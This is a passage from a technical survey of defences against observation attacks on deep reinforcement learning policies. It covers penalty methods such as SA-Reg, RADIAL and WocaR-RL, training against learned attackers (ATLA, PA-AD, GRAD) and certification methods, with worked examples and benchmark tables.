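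Since the robot's return can't fall below 0, the bound of $400\delta$ is informative only if $\delta$ is below about 0.013, which means the robot presses the reported side at most 51.3% of the time. In general, no gap can exceed $2\max|R|/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound adds nothing unless the average of $\mathrm{TV}_{\max}$ is below $1-\gamma$. For $\gamma=0.99$, which Zhang and colleagues use in their experiments, the average must be below 0.01. The bound is a good reason to make policies less sensitive, but it rarely gives a useful estimate of their worst-case return.

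### SA-Reg: penalising any change in the action

The penalty of Zhang and colleagues, now usually called SA-Reg, adds an estimate of this change to the training loss, multiplied by a weight that the engineer chooses. The total variation distance is awkward to compute for most distributions, so they replace it with the relative entropy, which bounds it:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(p,q)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12D(p\,\|\,q)}$$

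In continuous control, PPO usually draws actions from a Gaussian distribution whose mean $\mu(s)$ comes from a network. If the covariance $\Sigma$ is the same in every state, the penalty for one state is

$$\tfrac12\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)$$

For example, suppose a motor command has a standard deviation of 0.1 and a false report can shift its mean by 0.05. The penalty is then 0.125, which limits the total variation distance to 0.25. The actual distance is about 0.20.

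DQN has no action probabilities, since it always takes the action $a^*$ with the highest estimated value. Its version of the penalty is

$$\max\left\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\max_{a\ne a^*}\big[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\big],\,-c\right\}$$

The penalty stops falling once $a^*$ leads every other action by at least $c$, a small positive number, for every permitted report. Zhang and colleagues also give a version for DDPG, which trains a network to output a single continuous action. Even a tiny change in that action would give a total variation distance of 1, so they add Gaussian noise to the action to make the penalty grow with the distance between the actions.

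A policy that always takes the same action incurs no penalty, so a penalty that is too strong or comes too early can stop the robot from learning its task. Zhang and colleagues raise the budget slowly from zero to its full size, which it reaches three quarters of the way through PPO training. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), which applies the penalty to robots that share a space, adds another precaution. It holds the action distribution for the correct report fixed while computing the penalty, so training pulls the response to a false report towards the response to the correct one, not the other way round.

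The table compares ordinary PPO with PPO trained with the penalty (SA-PPO). Each score under attack is the lowest from five kinds of attack, and a stronger attack could lower it further.

| Robot | Budget | PPO, correct reports | PPO, attacked | SA-PPO, correct reports | SA-PPO, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,168 | 734 | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,620 | 914 | 4,912 | 2,468 |
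| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 |

The penalty helps on all three robots, but under attack Hopper still loses 60% of its score and Walker2d about half.

### Finding the worst report inside the penalty

Computing $\mathrm{TV}_{\max}$ or its substitutes requires finding the worst report in $B(s)$ for every state in the training data. One way is to search by following the gradient. A search that starts at the correct report would not move, because the action change is at its minimum of zero there and so its gradient is also zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore add random noise to each of the search's ten steps. The search can still miss the worst report, so the true maximum may be larger than the penalty.

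The alternative is to compute limits that the network's output cannot cross for any report in $B(s)$. Interval bound propagation, the method that requires the least computation, passes a range of values through the network instead of a single value. Suppose the input $x$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, one hidden unit computes $2x$, another computes $x$, and the output is the first minus the second. The first hidden unit lies between 1.8 and 2.2, and the second between 0.9 and 1.1. The lower limit on the output is then $1.8-1.1=0.7$, and the upper limit is $2.2-0.9=1.3$.

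These limits are valid but too wide, because the output equals $x$, which stays between 0.9 and 1.1. The method combined the lowest value of one unit with the highest value of the other, although no single input produces both. In a deep network, this extra width builds up from layer to layer.

Linear relaxation avoids much of this by tracking how each unit depends on the input. It gives the exact range in the example, but it has to approximate where the network is not linear. A common kind of hidden unit, the ReLU, passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, so its graph bends at zero. If the value going in lies between −1 and 3, the method puts a straight line above the graph, from 0 at −1 to 3 at 3, and another straight line below it. It can then combine these linear bounds through the whole network to calculate limits on the output.

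Zhang and colleagues estimate that interval bounds take about twice as much computation as an ordinary pass through the network, and that their method, which combines interval bounds with another technique, takes about three times as much. They don't use interval bounds alone because other researchers had found training with them unstable.

Training can minimise a computed upper limit on the action change, which guarantees that the true change is no larger than the limit. A search cannot guarantee this, but training with the search gave higher scores under attack on all three robots. Training with the computed limits scored 1,224 on Hopper, 2,076 on Walker2d and 4,690 on Humanoid, compared with the search results in the table. It may have scored lower because the limits were loose, and loose limits make training suppress changes that no permitted report could cause.

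### RADIAL: penalising costly changes

SA-Reg treats all changes in the action alike, even when the new action is just as good. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposes RADIAL, which accounts for how much worse the new action would be. Its training loss is a weighted average of the ordinary loss and an adversarial loss computed from interval bounds.

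For DQN, the adversarial loss compares the chosen action $a$ with every other action $y$. Let $\overline Q$ and $\underline Q$ be the upper and lower limits on the network's estimates over all permitted reports. The loss for one state is

$$\sum_y g_y\max\left(0,\;\overline Q(s,y)-\underline Q(s,a)+\tfrac12g_y\right),\qquad g_y=\max\big(0,\,Q(s,a)-Q(s,y)\big)$$

If the ranges for $a$ and $y$ don't overlap, no permitted report can make $y$ look better than $a$. The term $\frac12g_y$ also penalizes ranges that are too close together. The factor $g_y$ is how much worse $y$ is than $a$, so confusing two equally good actions adds no penalty.

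Suppose the sorting robot works from a camera image, and its network correctly values the matching button at 10 and the other at 9. If small changes to the image can move each estimate by up to 0.4, the matching button's estimate can fall to 9.6 and the other's can rise to 9.4. The robot will still always press the matching button, but the ranges are only 0.2 apart. The required gap is 0.5, so the loss is 0.3. If the estimates can move by up to 0.6, the ranges overlap by 0.2 and the loss is 0.7.

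For PPO, Oikarinen and colleagues evaluate the usual loss for an imagined worst-case policy. This policy gives each action with a positive advantage the lowest probability that any permitted report could produce, and each action with a negative advantage the highest. Different actions may need different reports to reach these extremes, so the imagined policy can be worse than any a real attacker could cause. They report that RADIAL takes between a tenth and a half as much computation as SA-Reg, partly because interval bounds are quick to compute.

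### WocaR-RL: avoiding states where small changes are fatal

A small change in the action can still be disastrous in some states. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot with two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. Both routes are equally good when reports are correct. But a slight swerve near the bomb is fatal, so the other route is safer even for a policy that hardly reacts to false reports.

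Their method, WocaR-RL, trains a second critic to estimate the return under attack. Let $A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s)$ be the set of actions that some report in $B(s)$ would make the policy choose. The critic estimates the solution of

$$\underline Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\min_{a'\in A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s')}\underline Q^\pi(s',a')\right]$$

Computing $A_{\mathrm{adv}}$ exactly is hard, so Liang and colleagues use limits on the network's output to obtain a larger set that contains it. The minimum over this larger set cannot be higher, so the solution is a lower bound on the true worst-case value. The critic learns from the robot's ordinary experience, without a trained attacker.

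WocaR-RL then makes actions with a high $\underline Q^\pi$ more likely. It also includes the SA-Reg penalty, with more weight on states where the best and worst actions differ greatly in value. In Pong, those are states where the ball is close to the paddle.

The critic needs that penalty because $\underline Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the value when the robot takes action $a$ now and the attacker misleads it only from the next step on. Training with the critic can therefore keep a robot away from the bomb, but it doesn't protect against a false report at the current step. In the sorting example, the presses don't affect where the part goes, so pressing the matching button always has a value 1 higher than pressing the other. A robot trained with the critic alone learns to press the reported side, and it gets a reward of 0 under attack.

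Results on the video game BankHeist, where attacks could change each pixel by up to 3/255, support the idea behind the critic. Without attacks, a DQN policy trained with SA-Reg scored 1,245 and one trained with WocaR-RL scored 1,220. Against an attack that uses gradients to change the action in each frame, they scored 1,176 and 1,214. An attacker that had learned to lower the score over the whole game did much more damage, reducing the SA-Reg policy's score to 489 and the WocaR-RL policy's to 754.

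### A common derivation

Andam and colleagues relate all three methods to the gap between nominal and worst-case return. They start from a general bound by Achiam and colleagues (2017) on the difference between two policies' returns, which contains a function of the state that the user may choose freely. Setting that function to zero gives the SA-Reg bound. Setting it to the value function $V^\pi$ gives

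$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\nu^*})\le-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi,\,a\sim\pi_{\nu^*}}\big[A^\pi(s,a)\big]+\frac{2\gamma\max|A^\pi|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\big[\mathrm{TV}_{\max}(s)\big]$$

The first term is RADIAL's loss for PPO without the clipping, up to a constant factor. It measures how bad the misled actions are in the states that the policy normally visits. The second term is the SA-Reg penalty, which accounts for the attacker leading the robot into other states. RADIAL omits the second term, which may explain why adding SA-Reg improves it in experiments.

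For a sorting robot that presses the reported side 60% of the time, the true gap is 2, the SA-Reg bound is 40, and the new bound is 23.6. The RADIAL term accounts for 2 of the 23.6, which matches the true gap because a press never changes which states come next in this example. The other 21.6 allows for presses that could change them.

The corresponding bound for WocaR-RL is less convincing as an explanation. It is

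$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\nu^*})\le-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi,\,a\sim\pi}\big[A^\pi_{\mathrm{wc}}(s,a)\big]+\frac{4\max|R|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\big[\mathrm{TV}_{\max}(s)\big]$$

where $A^\pi_{\mathrm{wc}}$ is the advantage of taking an action once while the attacker controls the reports at all later steps. By the identity of Kakade and Langford, the first term is exactly the gap with a minus sign. The formula therefore amounts to doubling the SA-Reg bound and subtracting the gap, a step that Andam and colleagues themselves use in one of their proofs. The result is true, but never tighter than the SA-Reg bound. For the robot that presses the reported side 60% of the time, it is 78.

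Making the first term smaller means making the gap larger. This fits the sorting example, where the critic alone favours the robot with the largest gap. The bound shows that the critic's term needs the SA-Reg penalty beside it, but not that the critic adds any protection. Andam and colleagues analyse a version of WocaR-RL without the penalty, which Liang and colleagues had included. That version did badly under attack until Andam and colleagues put the penalty back.

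### Tuning the penalty as a constraint

All three methods need a weight $\lambda$ for the penalty, which engineers usually find by training many policies with different weights. Andam and colleagues have training adjust it instead. Their methods, called RaC (robustness as a constraint), maximise the nominal return subject to a floor on the worst-case return. One way to set the floor is to allow the attacker to take at most a fraction $\eta$ of the current policy's return:

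$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\nu^*})\le\Delta_{\max}=\eta\,|J(\pi_k)|$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the policy before the update. Since nobody knows the true gap during training, an upper bound $C(\pi)$ takes its place. RaC-SA uses the SA-Reg bound and RaC-Radial uses the RADIAL bound. Training then alternates between two steps. It improves the policy on $J(\pi)-\lambda C(\pi)$, and it changes the weight by

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\kappa\,[\,C(\pi)-\Delta_{\max}\,]\big)$$

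with a small step size $\kappa$. The weight grows while the bound exceeds the tolerance and shrinks once it is within it. An ordinary penalty method is the special case in which $\lambda$ never changes.

A loose bound makes the constraint stricter than necessary. Suppose the sorting robot may lose at most 20% of its return. It could press the reported side up to 55.6% of the time if we applied this limit to the true gap, but only 50.25% of the time, or almost at random, if we applied it to the SA-Reg bound. With $\gamma=0.99$ and the same tolerance, even a policy that earned the maximum reward at every step would have to keep its average action change below 0.1%.

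A third method, RaC-Mono, requires that no update lower the worst-case return. It too relies on a bound that is hard to satisfy. If a sorting robot is more likely to press the reported side than the other, even an unchanged policy violates the constraint, although its worst-case return is the same as before. In effect, the method keeps pushing the policy to become less sensitive.

Andam and colleagues make several changes so that training works despite such large constants. They replace the largest possible reward with the largest reward in the latest batch of data. They rescale the gradient of $C$ to the same length as the gradient of the return, so that at $\lambda=0.1$ the constraint's term in the policy update is a tenth as long as the return's. For RaC-SA, this removes the constant $2\max|R|/(1-\gamma)^2$ from the policy update, so the constant affects only how $\lambda$ changes. They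 also cap $\lambda$ at 1 or less.

If $C$ stays far above the tolerance, $\lambda$ rises to its cap and stays there, and the method becomes a penalty with a fixed weight. The scores under attack did depend on $\eta$, which suggests that $\lambda$ did not always stay at its cap, though chance differences between training runs could also explain the variation. The RaC methods' worst scores under attack were higher than those of the other methods on all three robots in the study, but the rescaled gradients may have contributed as much to this as the constraint did.

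### What is still guaranteed after training

PPO collects its data with the old policy $\pi_k$, while the bounds concern the new one. The exact bound for RaC-SA therefore has an extra term for the difference between the two policies, which Andam and colleagues leave out of the training objective. They prove that if the new policy satisfies the remaining constraint, its true gap is at most

$$\Delta_{\max}+\frac{4\max|R|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k}}\big[D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi_{k+1},\pi_k)\big]$$

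With $\gamma=0.99$, an update that changes the action distribution by an average of 1% adds $400\max|R|$ to the permitted gap, which is twice the largest gap any policy can have. PPO's clipping discourages large updates but doesn't strictly limit them. The policy also may not satisfy the constraint to begin with, because $\lambda$ is capped and the data are only a sample.

With continuous actions, the bounds apply to the randomised policy that PPO trains, but engineers usually deploy a deterministic version that always takes the mean action. Andam and colleagues test that version too. Even a slight shift in a deterministic action gives a total variation distance of 1, so the gap bound no longer limits anything. Keeping the action noise during deployment would preserve the bound but make a robot's actions somewhat less precise.

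The limits on the network's output still apply after training. For any given state, an engineer can compute them for the finished policy and know that no report in $B(s)$ will move the action outside them, but this guarantee covers only that state. Oikarinen and colleagues decline to call methods like theirs "certified" defences, because training provides no certificate for data the network has not seen. For a robot with continuous actions, the limits show how far an attacker can shift a motor command but not how much the shift will reduce the reward, which depends on how the robot and its surroundings respond.

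## Training against a learned attacker

A penalty limits how far a false report can change the robot's action, but it doesn't give the robot practice in recovering from a wrong action. Some engineers therefore train the robot under attack. They argue that a policy is robust only to attacks no stronger than those it faced in training, so training should include the strongest attacker they can build.

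*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the argument with a small grid world. A robot has to walk past several traps to a goal, using a table of exact values instead of a neural network. If an attacker can report a neighbouring square instead of the true one, the policy that is optimal without an attack never reaches the goal and repeatedly walks into a trap. The weakness lies in the policy itself, since there is no network to be oversensitive.

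### Why early adversarial training failed

The first attempts added attacked states to the training data, as engineers do for image classifiers. In *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) trained DQN policies on the video games Pong and Breakout and began attacking the frames when the policies had almost finished learning. They used the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.004, about one brightness step in an 8-bit image. Scores fell and then recovered when 20% or 40% of the frames were attacked, but they did not recover during the experiment when 80% or more were attacked.

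Policies trained this way resisted later attacks better, but still poorly. In this Pong attempt, which Zhang and colleagues cited in 2020, the score under attack rose only from −21 to −5.

One reason is that DQN, unlike a classifier, has no fixed labels to train on. An altered picture of a cat still has the correct label "cat", but DQN's training target is the reward plus its own estimate of the next frame's value, so an attack on the next frame also corrupts the target. The attacks were also weak, since the fast gradient sign method optimizes each alteration only for the current frame.

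Training against weak attackers was a problem for simulated robots too. Zhang, Chen and colleagues retested a method by Pattanaik and colleagues that trains against attacks based on a network's value estimates. Under the strongest attack, agents trained this way scored 291 on Hopper and 733 on Walker2d, worse than ordinary PPO's 636 and 1,086. They did better than PPO on two other robots, but scored below 450 on both.

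### The attacker as a reinforcement learner

A stronger attacker has to plan ahead. An attacker facing a fixed memoryless policy has an ordinary Markov decision process to solve, so we can train it with reinforcement learning. If the problem is small and the dynamics are known, a planner can find the best attacker exactly, and the return against that attacker is the robot's worst-case return.

For larger problems, Zhang and colleagues use PPO to train a neural network as the attacker. The network receives the true state and outputs a change to each coordinate, which the program clips to the budget. The attacker needs no access to the robot's weights, because it learns only from the states and rewards that follow.

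The strongest earlier attack reduced an ordinary PPO policy's score on HalfCheetah from 7,117 to 489, leaving the robot almost stationary. By planning ahead, the learned attacker made the robot run backwards, which reduced the score to −660.

Training may still miss the best attacker $\nu^*$. Any attacker $\nu$ within the budget satisfies

$$J(\pi_{\nu^*})\le J(\pi_\nu)$$

so the return against a learned attacker is only an upper bound on the worst-case return. A low score shows that the policy is weak, but a high score may mean only that the attacker learned badly.

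### Alternating training

The method of Zhang and colleagues, ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), trains the robot and the attacker together. Each round has four steps:

1. The robot collects a batch of experience while a fixed attacker supplies its reports.
2. PPO updates the robot's policy from those reports, the robot's actions and the rewards.
3. The attacker collects a batch of its own against the fixed robot.
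4. PPO updates the attacker from the true states, its changes to them and the negated rewards.

The robot has to learn from the false reports in step 2. Training it on the true states gave worse results, because it won't have access to them when deployed. The robot faces a partially observable problem against a fixed attacker, so Zhang and colleagues also tried recurrent networks.

These were the results in 2021. Each score is the lowest under six kinds of attack, for the median of 21 training runs:

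| Robot | Budget | PPO | Penalty (SA-PPO) | ATLA | ATLA, recurrent | ATLA, recurrent, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 636 | 1,076 | 976 | 1,224 | 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 1,086 | 2,908 | 2,213 | 3,219 | 3,239 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | −660 | 3,028 | 2,170 | 2,485 | 4,806 |
| Ant | 0.15 | −872 | 2,511 | 33 | 716 | 3,765 |

With the same kind of network, ATLA alone did worse than the penalty alone on all four robots. Zhang and colleagues write that ATLA did better on Hopper and Walker2d, but their own figures show that it did worse. Combining ATLA with the penalty worked best on all four. The penalty mattered most on Ant, whose state has 111 coordinates, compared with 11 for Hopper. More coordinates give an attacker more ways to exploit an oversensitive network, but also make it harder to train a good attacker.

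### Choosing the harmful action first

An attacker that must choose every coordinate of a report learns slowly when the report is an image. If the sorting robot works from a camera image with 10,000 pixels, the attacker must learn 10,000 changes, although all that matters is whether they make the robot more likely to press $l$ or $r$.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, split the task in two. In their method, PA-AD, a "director" learns by reinforcement learning which change in the robot's action would do the most damage in the long run. An "actor" then searches for a report that produces this change. The actor does no learning of its own and uses the gradients of the robot's network. If the robot's policy outputs a single continuous action $\pi(s)$ and the director wants $\hat a$, the actor looks for

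$$\hat s=\arg\min_{x\in B(s)}\|\pi(x)-\hat a\|$$

Sun and colleagues prove that, in a finite problem, this division still finds the strongest attack if both parts work perfectly. A false report harms the robot only by changing its action probabilities. If shifting those probabilities in some direction hurts the robot, shifting them as far as the budget allows hurts it at least as much, so the director only has to choose the direction. In practice the director learns imperfectly and the actor's search is approximate, so the robot's return under the learned attack is still an upper bound on its worst-case return.

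In Pong, PA-AD reduced a DQN policy's score from 21 to −21 with a tiny budget of 0.0002. Zhang and colleagues' attacker, trained for the same number of steps, reduced it only to 20. PA-AD needs the policy's weights, which an engineer training a robot already has.

Sun and colleagues then put PA-AD in place of ATLA's attacker and called the result PA-ATLA. The table shows how far the earlier ATLA scores fell once PA-AD joined the attacks, and how PA-ATLA did under the same attacks:

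| Robot | ATLA with penalty, as reported in 2021 | Same method, with PA-AD among the attacks | PA-ATLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,772 | 1,232 | 1,529 |
| Walker2d | 3,239 | 1,224 | 2,248 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,806 | 2,576 | 3,840 |
| Ant | 3,765 | 220 | 2,986 |

The drop on Ant is the best evidence for the claim that a policy is only as robust as the strongest attacker it was trained against. It also shows how loose the upper bound from a learned attacker can be. But PA-AD is not always the strongest attacker. PA-ATLA's lowest score on Hopper came from the older attacker, which it had not been trained against.

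### Why alternating training can cycle

Suppose the sorting robot's attacker may send either report. If the attacker always lies, the robot does best by pressing the side opposite the report. The attacker then does best by telling the truth, so the robot does best by following the reports again. The attacker then goes back to lying, and the cycle repeats. Each new robot policy earns 1 a step against the attacker it trained on and 0 against the next one. Neither side ever learns to choose by coin toss, which would guarantee the robot an average of 0.5 a step.

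Smaller updates do not solve the problem. Let $f$ be the probability that the robot presses the reported side, and $h$ the probability that the report is true. The average reward per step is

$$fh+(1-f)(1-h)$$

The robot gains by raising $f$ whenever $h$ is above one half, and the attacker gains by lowering $h$ whenever $f$ is above one half. If both make small changes, $f$ and $h$ circle around one half without settling there.

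The circling stops if the attacker retrains fully after every small change to the robot. The attacker then reports the true state whenever $f$ is below one half and a false one whenever $f$ is above it. Either way, the robot's next update moves $f$ towards one half. But full retraining takes far more experience than the single update in ATLA.

Zhang and colleagues report that ATLA converged reliably on all their robots. Still, robustness did not rise steadily. Against one fixed type of attack, Hopper scored 631 after 40% of training, 3,181 after 80% and 2,244 at the end. Either cycling or the ordinary randomness of training could explain this. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) reports similar fluctuations in several other methods as their attackers grew stronger.

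### Training against a population

One remedy is to keep the old opponents. *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) adapts policy space response oracles, a method for solving large games. Its version, GRAD, stores a population of robot policies and a population of attackers, and records how each policy does against each attacker. It uses these results to compute an equilibrium, which consists of a random mixture of policies and a random mixture of attackers, chosen so that neither side can gain by switching to another member of its population. GRAD then trains a new policy against attackers drawn from their mixture and a new attacker against policies drawn from theirs, adds both to the populations and repeats.

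In the sorting example, the populations soon contain two robot policies, one that follows the reports and one that reverses them, and two attacker policies, one that tells the truth and one that lies. At equilibrium, each side uses each of its two policies half the time, and the robot averages 0.5. But if the robot draws a policy only once per episode, an attacker with memory can work out from the first press which policy it drew and mislead it from then on. The populations would have to add policies that deal with such attackers.

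Liang and colleagues prove that GRAD reaches an approximate equilibrium when episodes have a fixed maximum length, there are finitely many actions, and every new policy or attacker is close to the best response. Until GRAD reaches an equilibrium, each round must add at least one new deterministic policy or attacker, and only finitely many exist. This argument also requires a finite number of possible reports. The number of rounds can be extremely large, and the proof does not cover the experiments, which used robots with continuous actions.

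GRAD also trains against a more realistic kind of error. An ordinary attacker can push a reading up by the full budget at one step and down by the full budget at the next, as few real sensors would. Liang and colleagues therefore limit how much the error can change between steps:

$$\|(\hat s_{t+1}-s_{t+1})-(\hat s_t-s_t)\|\le\bar\varepsilon$$

They usually set $\bar\varepsilon$ to a fifth of the ordinary budget $\varepsilon$. A sensor that always reads two centimetres high satisfies this limit even with $\bar\varepsilon=0$.

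Against a policy trained with WocaR-RL, learned attackers did more damage when the limit was tight than when it was loose. Liang and colleagues suggest that an attacker with fewer options learns more easily. If so, the less restricted attackers missed more damaging attacks that were open to them, because loosening the limit only adds options.

Against these consistent attackers, GRAD's average score was 45% higher than the strongest competing method's. In a variant that compares each error with the average of the last ten, GRAD scored 2,736 on the simulated humanoid, compared with 2,017 for WocaR-RL and 1,573 for PA-ATLA. The gap was much smaller on HalfCheetah, where GRAD scored 4,439 and WocaR-RL scored 4,228. GRAD trained for 10 to 20 million steps and the ATLA methods for 2 to 10 million, so some of its advantage over them may come from longer training.

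### What the convergence proofs establish

*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* analyses training in which a nearly optimal attacker opposes the robot at every update. Let $\tilde J(\theta)$ be the worst-case return of a policy with weights $\theta$. After $K$ updates,

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla\tilde J(\theta_k)\|^2\;\le\;4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\Delta L}{K}}+\frac{2L_{\theta\vartheta}^2\,\delta}{\mu}$$

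Here $\sigma$ measures the noise in the gradient estimates, $\Delta$ is the largest possible improvement on the starting policy, and $L$ and $L_{\theta\vartheta}$ limit how abruptly the gradients can change. Quadrupling the number of updates halves the first term. The second term depends on $\delta$, the attacker's distance from the best attacker, and does not shrink as the robot trains longer.

A small gradient means that the policy is near a stationary point, where no small change to the weights improves the worst-case return much. A much better policy may exist elsewhere. The proof also assumes that the return curves upwards around the attacker's best choice, with curvature of at least $\mu>0$. This assumption fails in the sorting example because the reward is linear in $h$.

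According to the same paper, the strongest attackers create many extra stationary points, where training gets stuck at a robust policy with a low return. The paper's method, BARPO, adjusts the attacker's strength during training and consistently did better than training against a full-strength attacker. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead starts with a policy already trained on its task and fine-tunes it under attack.

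### Costs and the 2026 retest

Training against a learned attacker takes more experience because the attacker has to collect its own. Penalty methods need no extra experience, only more computation per update. Zhang and colleagues trained ATLA for 5 million steps on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, compared with 2 million for PPO and the penalty method, but they trained all three for 10 million steps on Ant. GRAD took 20 to 40 hours to train on one graphics processor.

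*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) compared six methods after training each for 2 million steps. It used the same small feedforward network for all of them and did not add the SA-Reg penalty to the other methods. Compared with PPO, training on HalfCheetah took 1.9 times as long with the penalty method, 2.1 times as long with ATLA and 3.9 times as long with PA-ATLA. PA-ATLA spent most of that time collecting data, because every attacked step includes a search for the false report.

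They then tested each method against 2,328 learned attackers, where earlier studies had typically used between 30 and about 200. They needed so many because the training settings that produced the strongest attackers of one policy seldom did so for another. These are the lowest scores:

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 3,796 | 1,129 | 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,028 | 859 | 543 |
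| WocaR-RL | −89 | 596 | 185 |
| ATLA | 343 | 869 | 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 1,934 | 615 | 1,624 |
| Advis | 4,111 | 1,569 | 2,155 |

ATLA and PA-ATLA did much worse than the penalties on HalfCheetah, though PA-ATLA beat them on Walker2d, where scores varied widely between episodes. ATLA was at a disadvantage in this test because it had less than half its original training on these robots and lacked both the recurrent network and the penalty that produced its best results in 2021. Still, the results show that training against a learned attacker does not replace those additions.

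The new method, Advis, trains no attacker. It estimates the return under attack by reweighting ordinary experience. For every action the robot took, it uses limits on the network's output to work out how much more or less likely an attack could make that action. It then multiplies these ratios along the sequence of steps:

$$\rho_t=\prod_{k=0}^{t}\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{wc}}(a_k\mid s_k)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_k\mid s_k)}$$

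Here $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy that collected the data, and $\pi_{\mathrm{wc}}$ is RADIAL's imagined worst-case policy. Suppose the sorting robot presses the reported side 60% of the time, and an attacker could flip its reports. A correct press has a ratio of 0.4/0.6, and a wrong press has a ratio of 0.6/0.4. Multiplying the ratios gives three correct presses in a row a weight of 0.30 and three wrong ones a weight of 3.4.

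Such products shrink towards zero or grow very large over long sequences, so Andam and colleagues use short windows and raise the budget gradually. With similar batch sizes, Advis took about 1.4 times as long as PPO. Its estimate is useful for training but does not bound the worst-case return, because the probabilities in $\pi_{\mathrm{wc}}$ may come from different reports and need not add up to 1.

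## Proving a lower bound on performance

ATLA's score on Ant collapsed once the evaluation included the PA-AD attack. Advocates of certification conclude from such cases that surviving every known attack is no evidence that an agent will survive the next one, so robustness has to be proved.

### Actions, values and returns

An action certificate guarantees that no report within the budget changes the policy's action at one step. A value certificate guarantees that the chosen action's Q-value is above some level, whichever nearby state is the true one. A return certificate guarantees a minimum return for a whole episode, which is what an engineer usually wants to know.

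Return certificates are much harder to obtain. If the environment is deterministic, the starting state is fixed and the action at every step of an episode is certified, an attack cannot change that episode. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) point out in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* that this guarantee fails if even one step is uncertified. A different action leads to states that the certificates may not cover, where the attacker has new choices. If an attacker can choose between two actions at each of 20 steps, there are about a million episodes to check, and random dynamics add more.

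Requiring every action to stay the same is also stricter than necessary. In Pong, a wrong move while the ball is far away usually does not lower the score.

### Bounding the network's outputs

The limits on a network's output that SA-Reg and RADIAL use in training can also certify a finished policy's action, if the range of its Q-value lies above all the others. CARRL, a method by Everett, Lütjens and How (2021), uses such limits to choose the action in the first place. The robot receives a report $x$ and assumes that the true state is within $\varepsilon$ of it. For each action, it computes a number $\underline Q(x,a)$ that the network's estimate cannot fall below for any state that close to $x$. It then takes the action with the highest such number:

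$$a=\arg\max_a\underline Q(x,a),\qquad \underline Q(x,a)\le\min_{\|s-x\|\le\varepsilon}Q(s,a)$$

Suppose a car's network assigns a value of 10 to overtaking and 9 to staying in lane. If the oncoming car could be close enough to reduce the value of overtaking to 6, while staying in lane is always worth at least 8, CARRL stays in lane. Sun and Zheng's robot makes the same pessimistic choice, but CARRL bases its choice only on the latest report.

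The guarantee of 8 applies to the network's estimate, so if that estimate is too high for staying in lane, the certificate may be too. Even exact Q-values would not give a return certificate, because they are defined for the case where nobody interferes with later steps. In the sorting example, each button's Q-value is at least 9 on either side, so a value certificate of 9 is valid. But if the attacker can send either report at every step, no robot can guarantee a return above 5 from both starts.

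The limits also become too wide to be useful in large networks. In *CROP*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) describe CARRL as suitable only for low-dimensional problems. They tested it on CartPole, a pole-balancing task with four measurements, and on a simulated highway with 25 measurements, but not on Atari games.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives certificates without any analysis of the network. The robot adds fresh Gaussian noise to each report before passing it to the policy:

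$$a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x_t+\delta_t),\qquad\delta_t\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)$$

If an attacker shifts a report by much less than $\sigma$, the policy receives nearly the same distribution of noisy reports as before. Its action probabilities therefore change little, however erratic the network is.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter made this precise for image classifiers in 2019. Take any event that has probability $p$ without an attack, such as the network choosing a particular label. After a shift of length $B$, its probability is still at least

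$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{B}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse function.

The formula describes the event that loses the most probability when a shift moves the bell curve of the noise a distance $B$ in some direction. In this event, the noise stays below a cut-off in that direction. For the event to have probability $p$ before the shift, the cut-off must be $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the centre of the curve, and the shift brings the centre $B$ closer to it. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about statistical tests, shows that no other event with probability $p$ loses more.

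### An attacker who adapts during the episode

The classifier result does not carry over directly to a whole episode, because an attacker can watch the robot's actions, infer something about the noise it has drawn, and use that to choose the next false report. Later shifts depend on earlier noise, so the noisy reports no longer follow a Gaussian distribution moved by a fixed amount.

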